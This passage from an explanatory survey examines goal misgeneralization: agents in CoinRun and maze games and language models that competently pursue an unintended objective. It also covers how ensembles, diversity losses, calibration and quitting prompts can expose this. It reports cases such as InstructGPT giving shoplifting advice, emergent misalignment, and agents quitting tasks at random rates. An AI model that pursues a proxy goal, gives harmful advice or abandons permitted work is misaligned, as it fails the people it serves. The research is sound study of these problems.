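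How much a late request matters depends on what happens when the agent reaches the wrong goal. Plaut notes that the elapsed-time rule works in CoinRun only because the wall is harmless and the coin stays where it was. He proposes a version of the game in which the character dies when it reaches the wrong goal. In that version, a threshold that fires at the wall would act too late, as would a rule that waits to see whether the level is taking too long.

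## Whether separately trained agents disagree

A single policy's action probabilities don't show what a rival policy would have done. In the earlier coin example, differences between policies accounted for 0.92 of the 1 bit of uncertainty. The obvious remedy is to train several agents and compare their choices. This multiplies the compute needed for training, but the designers don't need to know in advance which feature they overlooked. It works only if the agents end up with different objectives, which depends on what made training favor one objective when several fit equally well.

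### Underspecification and random seeds

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified if it could return many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Which one it returns can depend on arbitrary details such as the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights. The researchers varied such details in systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records. Models that had performed about equally well on held-out data behaved differently on stress tests, which are evaluations on inputs chosen to probe a particular behavior.

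D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with a structural conflict, where the training data reward the wrong behavior. For example, one skin-lesion classifier relied on the ink that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink may carry information that the rest of the image lacks, in which case the most accurate model for those images would have to use it. Two models trained in the same way should then share the defect. With underspecification, the models' failures vary, and the researchers use this variation to tell the two problems apart.

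CoinRun doesn't fit this division well. The task is underspecified, yet Langosco and colleagues' agents ran past the coin regardless of seed, as if the reward had favored the wall. Agreement between seeds therefore doesn't show that the training data fully determined what the agents learned, although disagreement is good evidence that it didn't.

### A thousand maze agents

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023), the largest study of how seeds affect goal misgeneralization, found plenty of variation. It revisited the maze agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to reach a yellow line, and that later preferred a yellow gem to a red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek noticed that when the game shrinks its picture to the 64-by-64 pixels the agent receives, the line vanishes about half the time and the gem only about a fifth of the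 time. Some of the apparent preference for yellow in the original test may therefore have come from agents that could not see the red line.

They built a simpler version with 5-by-5 mazes, no dead ends and objects in pure colors. Training an agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000 agents. Within each group, usually of 100, the agents differed only in their random seed, which also determined the training mazes. Each agent then played the same 1,000 test levels for every pair of objects.

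A competent agent sometimes steps on one object on its way to the other. When the researchers tested an agent with a yellow line and an invisible object, it hit the invisible object about 20% of the time. They therefore count choosing an object in 80% of runs as a full preference. They also checked that agents had kept their skills. A trained agent reached an object in about 4 steps on average, compared with 96 for one that moved at random.

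The first 100 agents were trained on a yellow line against textured backgrounds. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most strongly preferred the gem, though several had no preference and were just as capable. When the line was green, many of the same agents chose it, while others still chose the gem. When the line was blue, some agents became much less capable.

The agents' apparent choice between color and shape was largely an arbitrary choice of color channel. An agent receives an image as three channels, which are grids of numbers for red, green and blue. Yellow is bright in the red and green grids and dark in the blue one, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either bright grid or both. Nothing in training favors one over the other. Against a black background, a green line is invisible in the red grid, so an agent that relies on red can see only the gem.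 An agent that relies on green can see both objects, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspect that the agents that chose the line relied on green.

They tested this with 100 new agents trained on black backgrounds. When offered a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, presumably because they used both channels. An agent's choice between these lines accounted for 56% of the variance in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line, which supports the explanation but leaves 44% unexplained. The researchers trained another 100 agents to reach a red line on black, where only the red channel shows the object. When offered a yellow line and a red gem, which are equally bright in that channel, these agents also split about evenly. The researchers had expected no misgeneralization and could not explain the result.

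Finding rare outcomes requires training more agents. The researchers trained 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three colour grids, and tested them on 11 pairs of objects. One agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Another did worse than random movement when both objects were pure red, green or blue lines. Two more had no preference for the white line over a yellow one, apparently because they ignored the blue grid.

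Like the earlier maze results, these counts don't show how confident an agent was in any one maze. Comparing agents in the same maze avoids this problem, because if two agents go to different objects, their disagreement is visible even when each is confident.

### How often five agents agree

Suppose that a share *q* of training runs produces an agent that pursues the proxy and the rest produce agents that pursue the intended objective. On a conflict input, five independently trained agents all make the same choice with probability

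$$q^5 + (1-q)^5$$

| Share of runs that learn the proxy | Chance that five agents all agree | Agents needed for a 90% chance of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 5 |
| 80% | 33% | 11 |
| 95% | 77% | 45 |
| 99% | 95% | 230 |

An ensemble therefore detects ties that training breaks by chance, but mostly misses ties that training breaks by a shared bias. For example, five of the yellow-line agents would often disagree when choosing between a green line and a yellow gem, but much less often when choosing between a red line and a yellow gem on textured backgrounds. Ramanauskas and Şimşek attribute this difference to the backgrounds, whose colors are spread unevenly over the three grids. Whether an ensemble reveals a conflict can thus depend on image details that nobody chose with objectives in mind.

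Separately trained CoinRun agents seem to share a bias toward running to the wall, but a handful of seeds is too few to measure how strong it is. If ten out of ten agents run to the wall, the true share of agents that do so could still be as low as 74%, since all ten would do so 5% of the time at that share. An ensemble of five agents would all agree only 22% of the time if the share were 74%, but 95% of the time if it were 99%. Training twenty agents would usually be enough to distinguish these two shares, since all twenty would run to the wall only 0.2% of the time at 74%, but 82% of the time at 99%.

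Adding agents until one dissents creates another problem, because averaging dilutes a single dissent. Suppose four agents give "right" a probability of 0.99 and a fifth gives it 0.01. The mutual information is about 0.65 bits, and the average is 0.79, low enough to trigger a call for help if the threshold is 0.9. With one dissenter among 230 agents, the average is 0.986, which is too high to trigger a call. A designer could instead call for help whenever any agent dissents. But if each agent independently makes a harmless odd choice on 1% of ordinary steps, at least one of the 230 will do so on about 90% of those steps, and each time the system will call for help unnecessarily.

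### What plain ensembles have in common

Experiments on image classifiers can directly test whether a second network finds the feature that the first one missed. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) used Waterbirds, a dataset for telling waterbirds from landbirds. The networks trained only on pictures of waterbirds over water and landbirds over land, so bird and background predicted the label equally well. On the combination of bird and background with the lowest accuracy, an ordinary ensemble of two networks scored 34.8%, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

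To check whether combining the two networks had hidden one that relied on the birds, the researchers used some labeled test images to pick the better network. Accuracy rose only to 36.0%, so neither had learned to rely on the birds. In a smaller experiment with three equally predictive features, independently trained networks all used a roughly equal mixture of the three. Networks that share a bias toward the same mixture will also tend to agree, even though none of them relies on a single feature.

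In *Agree to Disagree*, Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) trained ensembles of four networks on five categories of photographs and measured their confidence on photographs from a different collection. Many of the averaged predictions still had a probability above 0.9. The networks were wrong together often enough that an ordinary confidence threshold would have missed many of the unfamiliar images.

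More recent work finds that disagreement depends heavily on how an ensemble is built. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) compares separately trained networks with BatchEnsemble, a cheaper method in which the members share most of their weights. In a test on handwritten digits with four-member ensembles, the separate networks disagreed substantially on altered and unfamiliar images. The BatchEnsemble members almost never disagreed on any kind of image, and their weights were nearly identical, so the ensemble may in effect be a single network. The separate networks' disagreement is encouraging, but it occurred on images that are hard to read. It doesn't show that the networks would disagree over which of two clear features to follow.

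Models with different weights can still give the same answers. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) describes ensembles of small output networks, called heads, that share one fixed feature extractor. The heads start from different random weights but are trained on the same features and labels with the same loss, so they can end up computing nearly the same function. *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (2026) tests requiring the ensemble members' weights to differ. On digits, a diversity score that runs from 0 to 1 was 0.015 with or without that requirement. Training the members' outputs to vary independently raised the score to 0.52, though it varied widely between runs.

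Sharing a feature extractor between heads is a particular worry for a CoinRun agent. If the extractor has discarded information about the coin, as Trinh and colleagues suspected theirs had, adding more heads can't recover it.

### LEEP and resampled levels

Ensembles of policies can also improve an agent's behavior without any attempt to find rival objectives. Ghosh and colleagues, whose guessing game showed how training rewards certainty, turned their proposal for linked policies into an algorithm called LEEP. It draws several random samples, with replacement, from the training levels and trains one policy on each with PPO. It then combines the policies by taking the highest probability that any of them gives to each action and rescaling the results to add up to 1:

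$$\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{\max_i \pi_i(a\mid s)}{\sum_{a'}\max_i \pi_i(a'\mid s)}$$

Here *s* is the situation and *a* is the action. This rule keeps a minority of policies from being outweighed by the majority. If three policies give "right" a probability of 0.99 and a fourth gives "left" 0.99, the highest value for each direction is 0.99, so the combined policy gives each 50%. Averaging would give "right" 74.5%. Under this rule, a single policy favoring "left" would produce the same even split among 230 policies. This solves the dilution problem, but it also gives equal weight to a policy that is simply mistaken.

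During training, LEEP penalizes each policy for differing from the combined policy, which discourages disagreement. It does this because a single agent must eventually act, and a set of policies that no single policy can imitate is of little use to that agent.

Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP with four policies on four Procgen games, using 200 training levels for each game. On new levels, LEEP clearly beat ordinary PPO in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and matched it in BigFish with less variation between seeds. With only 50 Maze levels, PPO's performance on new levels fell during training until it was worse than the random policy it started from, while LEEP avoided this decline. An ensemble without the penalty also improved on PPO, but by less. Averaging the policies' action probabilities worked less well than taking the highest ones.

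These tests used new levels of the same kind as the training levels, so the gains are in skill. LEEP's main practical advantage is that it needs no test data, but resampling can only bring out differences that the training levels contain. Suppose 1 of the 200 levels had a moved coin. Each policy's sample would miss that level with a probability of 37%, so in 82% of cases some of the four policies would train on it and others would not. If no level has a moved coin, going to the coin and going to its usual location earn the same reward in every sample, and all four policies can share a bias toward the same one.

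### Training models to disagree

A designer can expose such a tie by rewarding the models for disagreeing where the training labels don't determine the answer. Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, trains one network with two or more heads and needs unlabeled images from the setting where the system will work. Every head has to label the training images correctly, and an extra loss term pushes the heads towards statistically independent answers on the unlabeled images.

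That term is the mutual information between the predictions of two heads:

$$\mathcal{L}_{MI} = D_{KL}\big(p(\hat y_1,\hat y_2)\,\|\,p(\hat y_1)\,p(\hat y_2)\big)$$

Mutual information measures how far the heads' joint predictions are from what independent heads would produce. Suppose the unlabeled set contains the images from the simplicity-bias experiments that join a zero or a one to a car or a truck, with all four combinations equally common. If both heads classify by the digit, knowing one answer reveals the other, and the mutual information is 1 bit. It is also 1 bit if the second head always gives the opposite answer to the first. Two such heads can still depend on the same feature, which is why the researchers did not simply reward disagreement. If one head classifies by the digit and the other by the vehicle, the mutual information is zero.

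A person then has to label a few images to settle which head is right. DivDis selects the unlabeled images on which the heads disagree most, and keeps the head that gets the most right once they are labeled. The standard setting uses 16 labels, though one was enough for the digit-and-vehicle images. On recombined versions of those images, DivDis reached over 75% accuracy, while several earlier methods did no better than guessing. On the Waterbirds task, where the plain ensemble had failed, it scored 82.4% on the worst combination of bird and background.

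Pagliardini and colleagues developed a similar method, D-BAT, at about the same time. It trains the first model normally and then trains a second with a penalty for agreeing with it on unlabeled data. For a question with two possible answers, the penalty is

$$-\log\big(p_1^{(0)}p_2^{(1)} + p_1^{(1)}p_2^{(0)}\big)$$

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two models' probabilities for answers 0 and 1. The sum in brackets is the chance that the models disagree if each draws its answer at random. If both give the same answer 0.99, that chance is about 2% and the penalty is 3.9. If the second model gives that answer only 0.01, the penalty drops to 0.02. The second model can't earn this low penalty by ignoring the training data, because it also has to fit the training labels.

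In one test, the color and shape of a digit both predicted its label perfectly in training. When the researchers made the colors random, a normally trained model scored 12.3% on ten digits, little better than guessing. The better of the two D-BAT models scored 90.2%. The researchers also proved, for a simplified case with one color feature and one shape feature, that if the first model uses only color, the second will use only shape. The proof requires unlabeled data in which color and shape appear in new combinations.

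That requirement affected D-BAT's results on images that join a digit to a car or truck. Normal training scored 50.0%. D-BAT scored 73.3% when its unlabeled images came from the test distribution, but only 58.0% when they showed frogs, cats and other things instead of cars and trucks. Pagliardini and colleagues also warn that if the unlabeled images are easy to tell apart from the training images, the second model can learn to spot them and disagree with the first model only on those, without learning any new feature.

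The D-BAT ensemble's averaged confidence was lower, which is the important result for a confidence threshold. On the unfamiliar photographs that plain ensembles had labeled with high confidence, most of its probabilities were below 0.7. Its accuracy on familiar images was 91.2%, compared with 92% for the plain ensemble. Each member can still be wrongly certain, because the lower average comes from disagreement between members.

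Low confidence produced this way is not always informative. D-BAT penalizes agreement on every unlabeled image, including those where all sensible rules give the same answer. In CoinRun, a second policy might stand still whenever a coin appears in the middle of a level. It would fit all the training levels and disagree with the first policy. A monitor would then call for help at the right time, even though the second policy had not learned to pursue the coin. Pagliardini and colleagues rely on the network's simplicity bias to limit such contrived rules. They aim for the best of the several simplest rules that fit the data, which helps only if the intended objective is one of them.

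### Diversity losses in newer models

It is unclear whether training for diversity in general works outside these constructed examples. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) compared ensembles trained to be diverse with ordinary ones whose members differ only by chance. With image classifiers, training the members to have dissimilar internal representations clearly improved the accuracy of a simple classifier fitted to their combined features and tested on images from a different distribution.

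With language models, Yunis found no version of the same loss that beat an ordinary ensemble on text from a different distribution. Penalizing similar outputs made no significant difference either, nor did giving extra weight to words that earlier models had got wrong or had been too sure about. These experiments measured average prediction quality, so a method could in principle uncover a rival objective without improving that score. Still, they give no reason to expect that adding a diversity loss to a large model will reveal different objectives that fit its training data equally well.

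Agents can also share a bias and still disagree on some inputs. In Brown and Young's maze experiments, crosses were the most influential feature across the agents trained on a single goal, and black was the least. Five agents trained on a black cross would probably all lean towards other crosses, but they might disagree about two objects whose features carry similar weight. A designer who describes an ensemble as diverse or uniform therefore needs to specify the inputs.

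### ACE and the moved coin

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied the idea of rival hypotheses to the moved coin. Their algorithm, ACE, looks for different reward functions that fit the training data, whereas DivDis and D-BAT look for different classifiers. The agent first trained on ordinary levels and recorded which situations brought a reward. It then explored 50 levels with moved coins, mostly by moving right and without receiving any reward, and saved the images from the first 50 steps of each level. Using the images from both sets of levels, ACE produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

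A "prudent" agent pursued the average of the two candidate rewards without any human help. For the other agent, a person looked at two images, one typical of what each candidate scored highly, and supplied a single bit of information by picking the one that showed success. That agent then trained for 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, using the chosen reward function in place of real rewards.

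The ACE agent was compared with a standard agent and with a baseline that ignores the coin and randomly alternates between running right and moving diagonally right. The standard and ACE agents each played 50,000 new levels.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Percentage points above baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Coin-blind baseline | 55.50% | – |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% | 9.92 |
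| ACE agent with one human answer | 71.70% | 16.20 |

Armstrong and colleagues describe the last result as a more than fourfold improvement over the standard agent, based on the two agents' gains over the baseline (16.20 against 3.63). Their agent got the coin in 72% of levels, compared with 59% for the standard agent. This is progress, but it falls short of the solution claimed in the paper's subtitle. The baseline is also crude because it doesn't try to avoid monsters or pits, so the standard agent's small advantage over it may come from surviving longer, as the researchers suggest.

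Individual levels give better evidence that the objective changed. In one, the standard agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it, while the ACE agent went back for the coin. The prudent agent also improved, even though nobody told it which reward was correct. Averaging the candidate rewards suits CoinRun, where an agent can usually collect the coin on its way to the wall. It would help less in a game where pursuing one reward rules out the other.

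ACE is proprietary, so outsiders can't examine how it arrived at these two candidates. The two sets of images also differed in many other ways, including the scenery and the positions of the monsters, and with worse luck an algorithm could have based its second reward function on any of these differences. The method also requires access to levels with moved coins before the agent has to perform in them. This is easier than randomizing the coin's position in training, which requires designers to realize that the position matters and to supply the correct reward. But images collected in advance can reveal a conflict only if some of them show a moved coin.

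## Ambiguous examples in language models

The agents in the coin and maze games started from random weights, so they learned only from levels in which the objectives coincided. By contrast, developers first pretrain a language model on a vast body of text, which exposes it to many tasks before anyone gives it ambiguous examples. Pretraining could make a confidence threshold more or less effective. The model may already represent the feature that the designers care about, in which case gradient starvation can't stop it from learning that feature. But it may also be strongly biased toward one reading of the examples, like the Bayesian learner with prior odds of 999 to 1, and then its confidence would barely fall on a conflict input.

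### Pretrained models and mismatched birds

The best evidence that pretraining helps comes from image models. In *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) studied active learning, where a model picks the examples a person labels next. They used a version of Waterbirds in which 95% of the training pictures show a bird on its usual background. They fine-tuned a pretrained image network on 40 labeled pictures. The network then picked the 5 unlabeled pictures on which it was least confident, a person labeled them, and they joined the training set. This cycle of training and labeling repeated until the network had 320 extra labels. A control network received randomly chosen pictures.

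On test pictures where bird and background were unrelated, the network that picked its own examples scored 11 percentage points higher than the control. Most of the gain came from mismatched pictures, such as landbirds over water, where accuracy rose by 25 points. The network needed a fifth as many labels to match the control's final accuracy, and it picked mismatched pictures far more often than it would have by chance. An unpretrained network of the same design gained no accuracy, or even lost some, when it picked its own examples, and it picked disproportionately many pictures with water in the background, whichever bird they showed.

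The pretrained network's confidence fell when the bird and the background pointed to different labels, although nothing in its training had marked backgrounds as a problem. This is evidence against the simple account, in which a rival objective leaves no trace in the confidence score. The drop occurred even though the training loss had pushed the network's confidence on its training pictures close to certainty. The researchers stopped each round of training once the loss had dropped to a thousandth of its starting value. For a network that starts by guessing between two labels, that means an average probability of about 99.9% for the correct one.

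Tamkin and colleagues think pretraining helps because it makes the relevant features linearly separable, meaning that a weighted sum of the network's internal numbers can be used to distinguish them. They trained linear classifiers to identify both the bird and the background from a late layer. The classifiers were right 40% of the time for the pretrained network and 31% for the unpretrained one, compared with 25% for guessing. The difference is smaller than the paper's phrase "far more linearly separable" suggests, but the explanation fits the two-feature model. If both features are available from the start, training puts some weight on each, and they partly cancel on a conflict input.

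The two objectives did not match perfectly in the training data, though. A random draw of 40 pictures would include two mismatched ones on average, and 87% of draws would include at least one, so the network had probably seen some evidence against relying on the background. Active learning also only requires ranking pictures by confidence. If the network's confidence fell from 99.99% to 99.6% on mismatched pictures, active learning would select them first, but a system that flags pictures below 90% confidence would miss them.

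The gains were smaller on other tasks, at 2 points for detecting people in photographs where buildings and trees were misleading cues and 1 point for predicting star ratings from Amazon reviews, the only text task. On tissue samples and satellite images, which look unlike the pretraining pictures, picking uncertain examples was no better than picking at random. *Plex* (2022) supports the general pattern with other image models. The best-pretrained models needed roughly 30% fewer labels when they selected uncertain examples, and active learning worked much better with pretraining than without it.

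### Three signals from a language model

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Researchers can estimate its uncertainty in at least three ways. They can compute the probability of its answer, ask the same question repeatedly and see how much the answers vary, or ask the model how confident it is.

For an answer of one token, the probability and the variation across samples carry the same information. An answer with a probability of 65% will appear in about 13 of 20 samples. All 20 samples come from one policy, so unlike an ensemble, they can't show what a separately trained model would have answered. With longer answers, the two signals can differ because a model may word the same answer in many ways. Stated confidence is also generated text, and it may not match the probabilities.

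In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) compared these signals on 539 sets of three related questions. In each set, one question has a single correct answer, another has several, and the third lacks a detail needed to answer it, so the model should ask for clarification. They tested 16 uncertainty measures on five models. For each measure, they discarded answers in order, starting with the least confident, and checked how quickly the quality of the rest improved. A measure scores 1 if it orders the answers perfectly and 0 if it does no better than chance.

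| Signal | Clear questions only | Questions with several valid answers | Clear and ambiguous questions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Agreement between samples | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 |

Every signal got worse on the harder mixtures, but for opposite reasons. When a question has several valid answers, the model spreads its probability over them and appears uncertain, even though any of them would be acceptable. When a question is ambiguous, the model tends to settle on one reading and answer consistently, so it appears confident when it should ask for clarification. The ambiguous questions therefore resemble the moved-coin case. Stated confidence revealed the ambiguity in some cases where the other signals did not.

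An earlier study, *Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?* (2024), found a similar gap between what models report and how they behave. Some models could recognize an ambiguous sentence when asked. Another experiment, which did not mention ambiguity, measured how well two continuations, one for each reading, fit the sentence. The difference in fit should shrink when the sentence is ambiguous, but it did not shrink significantly for any model. This may be partly because many ambiguous sentences have a usual reading, which people also prefer.

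### Examples that fit two rules

Ambiguous examples are closer to CoinRun than ambiguous questions are, because the question is clear and the examples leave open only the rule for answering it. An ambiguous question lacks information that the user could supply. Researchers can put ambiguous examples in a prompt, which leaves the model's weights unchanged, or use them for fine-tuning.

*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) tested GPT-3 models on prompts in which two features, such as a text's sentiment and its punctuation, predicted the labels equally well. The models had clear preferences, including a strong one for sentiment over punctuation. Adding an instruction or more meaningful label words often shifted a preference, but strong preferences were hard to overcome. In Bayesian terms, pretraining had given the models uneven prior odds.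 *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (2022), which introduced a similar test for people and models, cautions that real examples may fit any number of tasks, not just two.

In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 200 examples, each with two numbers and an answer. Every answer fits both "add 2 to the first number" and "subtract 2 from the second". For example, the answer for 7 and 11 is 9. They then tested the model on pairs such as 17 and 5, where the two rules give different answers, 19 and 3.

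The model followed the first-number rule on 65.3% of the test pairs and the second-number rule on the other 34.7%, so every answer was correct by one rule or the other. It never produced a compromise such as 11 or made an arithmetic mistake. On each pair it competently pursued one of the two objectives, though not always the same one.

Gao and colleagues report no probabilities, so we can't tell whether a confidence threshold would have caught this. If the model gave the first-number answer a probability of about 65% on every pair and sampled its answers, a 90% threshold would have flagged all of them. It would have flagged none if the model gave one rule a probability of 99% on some pairs and the other rule 99% on the rest. The totals could be nearly the same in both cases, and the same ambiguity applies to the mouse that reached the cheese in 71.4% of mazes. If the model always gave its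 most likely answer, a uniform 65% preference would have produced the first-number answer on every pair, so the split would have to come from differences between pairs or between training runs. Sampling answers to the same pair many times would show whether the model gave nearly all its probability to one rule on that pair.

The researchers could get the model to follow either rule by describing both in words during training. Their method rewards the model for giving the right answer after a description of the intended rule and penalizes it for giving the same answer after a description of the other rule. After training, without a description in the prompt, the model followed the intended rule on 96.3% of pairs when that was the first-number rule and on 100% when it was the second-number rule. When the researchers only added the intended rule's description to each training example, the figures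 were 54.2% and 51.6%. The model could therefore learn either rule, but designers can use this method only if they know which other rule to exclude.

Gao and colleagues also tested more natural data, where the tie was less exact. They fine-tuned the same model on a small set of sentence pairs to judge whether one sentence follows from the other. It scored 92% on ordinary pairs, but 39.2% on pairs designed so that shared words wrongly suggest that one sentence follows. A model relying only on shared words would have got almost all of these designed pairs wrong, so the misleading cue dominated but did not completely replace the intended rule.

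### Why quiz results don't settle the matter

The evidence on confidence is better for cases where a model simply lacks knowledge. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested 14 chat models on five sets of multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability each model gave to the letter it chose. A calibrated model is right on, for example, 90% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 90%. Most of the models were overconfident, and the more accurate ones were no better calibrated.

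The models' confidence still helped distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model always gives correct answers a probability of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.8. It is badly calibrated, but a threshold of 0.85 would separate its correct and wrong answers perfectly. Plaut and colleagues measured this separation on the scale that Hendrycks and Gimpel used, where guessing scores 50%. It ranged from 52% for Falcon 7B, which answered 29% of questions correctly, to 86% for GPT-4 Turbo, which answered 87% correctly. Across the models, the correlation between accuracy and separation was 0.83.

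The researchers also gave models 1 point for a correct answer and none for abstaining, and deducted 1 or 2 points for a wrong answer. Scores improved substantially when models abstained below a confidence threshold, which was chosen using only 20 labeled questions. All 14 models date from 2024 or earlier, but the trend suggests that more capable models should separate correct answers from wrong ones at least as well.

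Each of these questions has one correct answer, and a model that hasn't learned it will often spread its probability across several options. With rival objectives, a model may have learned exactly what each one calls for. In the earlier example of a model trained on an engineer's labels for program code, the model could be certain that a snippet is faulty and equally certain that the engineer would miss the fault. If it had learned to predict the engineer, it would confidently label the code correct.

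A high average separation score can also hide a failure to distinguish confident errors from correct answers. The score compares random correct answers with random errors, so it is a weighted average over the kinds of error. Suppose nine tenths of a model's errors come from missing knowledge, with a separation of 90%. The rest come from pursuing a rival objective with the same confidence as on correct answers, which gives a separation of 50%. The overall score is then 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 50% = 86%, the same as GPT-4 Turbo's. One of the five question sets, TruthfulQA, comes closer to testing for rival objectives because its questions tend to elicit common misconceptions, but the published scores are averages over all five sets.

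### A needless question

A system that asks for clarification can seem safe even if it has learned to ask for the wrong reason. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions such as *x* + *y* − 3. In every dialogue, the computer asked the user for the values of exactly two unknown variables and then gave the answer. The researchers tested the model on expressions with zero to three unknowns.

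With one or three unknowns, the model asked for the right values and then answered. With no unknowns, it still asked a question first. Given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" and, after the user replied "6", correctly answered 8. Both "ask for each unknown value" and "ask at least one question before answering" fit all ten dialogues, and the two rules differ only when there are no unknowns. The model's behavior with one and three unknowns rules out a third rule, "always ask exactly two questions".

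The model produced the question "What's 6?" because it had learned a pattern of asking from the dialogues, and that pattern misgeneralized, as running to the wall did. The question doesn't show how sure the model was of the sum, so a monitor that counted requests for clarification would wrongly record it as caution. A model exposed only to complete expressions might instead fill in a missing value without asking for it.

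The example also bears on how widespread goal misgeneralization is. Plaut has written that, to his knowledge, researchers have demonstrated it only in video games, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still illustrates it with the coin-collecting agent. But Shah and colleagues offer their arithmetic assistant as a case in a language model, with no reinforcement learning involved. It fits their definition because the model could add 6 and 2 but competently pursued a different aim. One could object that the prompt was not fully ambiguous. The example dialogues fit both aims, but the prompt also told the model to give the value once it knew all the variables, and the model ignored that instruction.

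Gao and colleagues' experiment is a clearer example. The rules fit the training data equally well, and whichever rule the designers intended, the model competently followed an unintended one on at least a third of the inputs where the rules conflicted. Plaut's claim is therefore too strong if taken literally. It is more defensible if he means only cases with serious consequences, since a needless question wastes a few seconds and a wrong sum in a synthetic test harms nobody.

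More serious candidates are harder to classify. Shah and colleagues suggest that InstructGPT, an early model tuned to follow instructions, may have learned to be informative even when that is harmful, since it gave detailed advice on shoplifting. They concede that the people who rated its training answers may have preferred such advice, in which case the feedback was at fault. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) discusses goal misgeneralization alongside emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning on a narrow subject makes a model misbehave broadly. The training data for emergent misalignment often consist of harmful advice or examples of cheating, so they are not clean data that fit a good and a bad objective equally well.

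### Agents that may quit

When language models act through software tools, guessing at an unclear instruction can cost money or expose private data. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents would quit such tasks. They ran 12 models on 144 simulated tasks with harmless but incomplete instructions, such as giving a named person access to a delivery when it isn't clear who is meant. One prompt did not mention quitting, another said the agent could quit at any time, and a third said it must quit if it needed more information or could not rule out negative consequences. Another language model rated the agents' safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3.

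Permission to quit alone raised the average safety score by 0.17, while the explicit instruction raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Bonagiri and colleagues conclude that agents have a "compulsion to act" that the option of quitting does not overcome.

An agent that quit tasks at random would also become safer, just as the CoinRun agent did better when it called the expert at random, so the size of the safety gain doesn't show that agents quit at the right moments. The last column below shows the estimated safety score for random quitting at the same rate, assuming that a task abandoned at the start earns the full 3 points.

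| Model | Quit rate with permission | Quit rate with instruction | Safety without quitting | Safety with instruction | Estimate for random quitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 34% | 72% | 1.01 | 2.22 | 2.45 |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 58% | 0.89 | 1.87 | 2.11 |
| GPT-5 | 1% | 12% | 1.78 | 2.11 | 1.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1% | 0% | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

By this estimate, random quitting could account for the whole gain of Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4o. GPT-5 quit few tasks but improved by more than random quitting would explain, either because it quit the most dangerous tasks or because the warning made it more careful on the rest. Bonagiri and colleagues take the small loss in helpfulness as a sign that agents mostly abandoned tasks they would have mishandled. That is plausible for Claude 4 Sonnet, which lost only 0.02 points, but less so for GPT-4o, which lost 0.31.

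The study did not measure token probabilities, so it can't show whether the agents were confident when they carried on. It does show how much an agent's willingness to stop depends on its instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, quit 5.6% of tasks when the prompt only permitted quitting and 18.8% when the prompt specified when it must quit. All the tasks were incomplete by design, so the study also can't show whether the instruction makes agents sensitive to ambiguity or just more likely to quit. Testing that would require including complete tasks, where quitting is unnecessary.

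## Asking for help when candidate objectives disagree

A designer can write down several objectives that fit the training data and have the agent ask for help whenever those objectives require different actions, rather than rely on the agent to judge when a task is unclear. Because this rule doesn't depend on confidence, even an agent that is 99% sure it should run right will ask for help if another objective that fits the data just as well requires a jump.

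### Knows what it knows

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) defines KWIK learning, in which a program must either answer accurately or output "I don't know". The program starts with a class of hypotheses, one of which is true. Inputs arrive one at a time, in an order that may be as unhelpful as possible. After each "I don't know", the program receives the correct answer. One wrong answer makes the whole run a failure, although the full definition allows small inaccuracies and a small probability of failure. The number of "I don't know"s must also stay below a fixed bound, because otherwise a program could succeed by never answering.

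One of their examples shows how a learner can go wrong by guessing. An agent repeatedly travels to a goal by one of three paths and wants the lowest-cost one. The cost of each stretch is a weighted sum of three features, and the agent has to learn the weights. After one trip along the middle path, which costs 13, weights of 1, 1 and 1 fit every cost the agent has observed. With those weights the top path would cost 14, so the agent keeps to the middle path forever. The true weights are 1, 2 and 0, which fit the first trip equally well, and the top path actually costs 12. A KWIK learner checks whether its observations determine a cost before relying on it. One stretch of the top path depends on the third feature alone, and the first trip does not determine that feature's weight, so the learner has a reason to try the top path.

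For a finite list of hypotheses, Li and colleagues give a simple method called the enumeration algorithm. It keeps the version space *V*, which at first contains the whole list. For each input *x*, it collects the answers of the surviving hypotheses:

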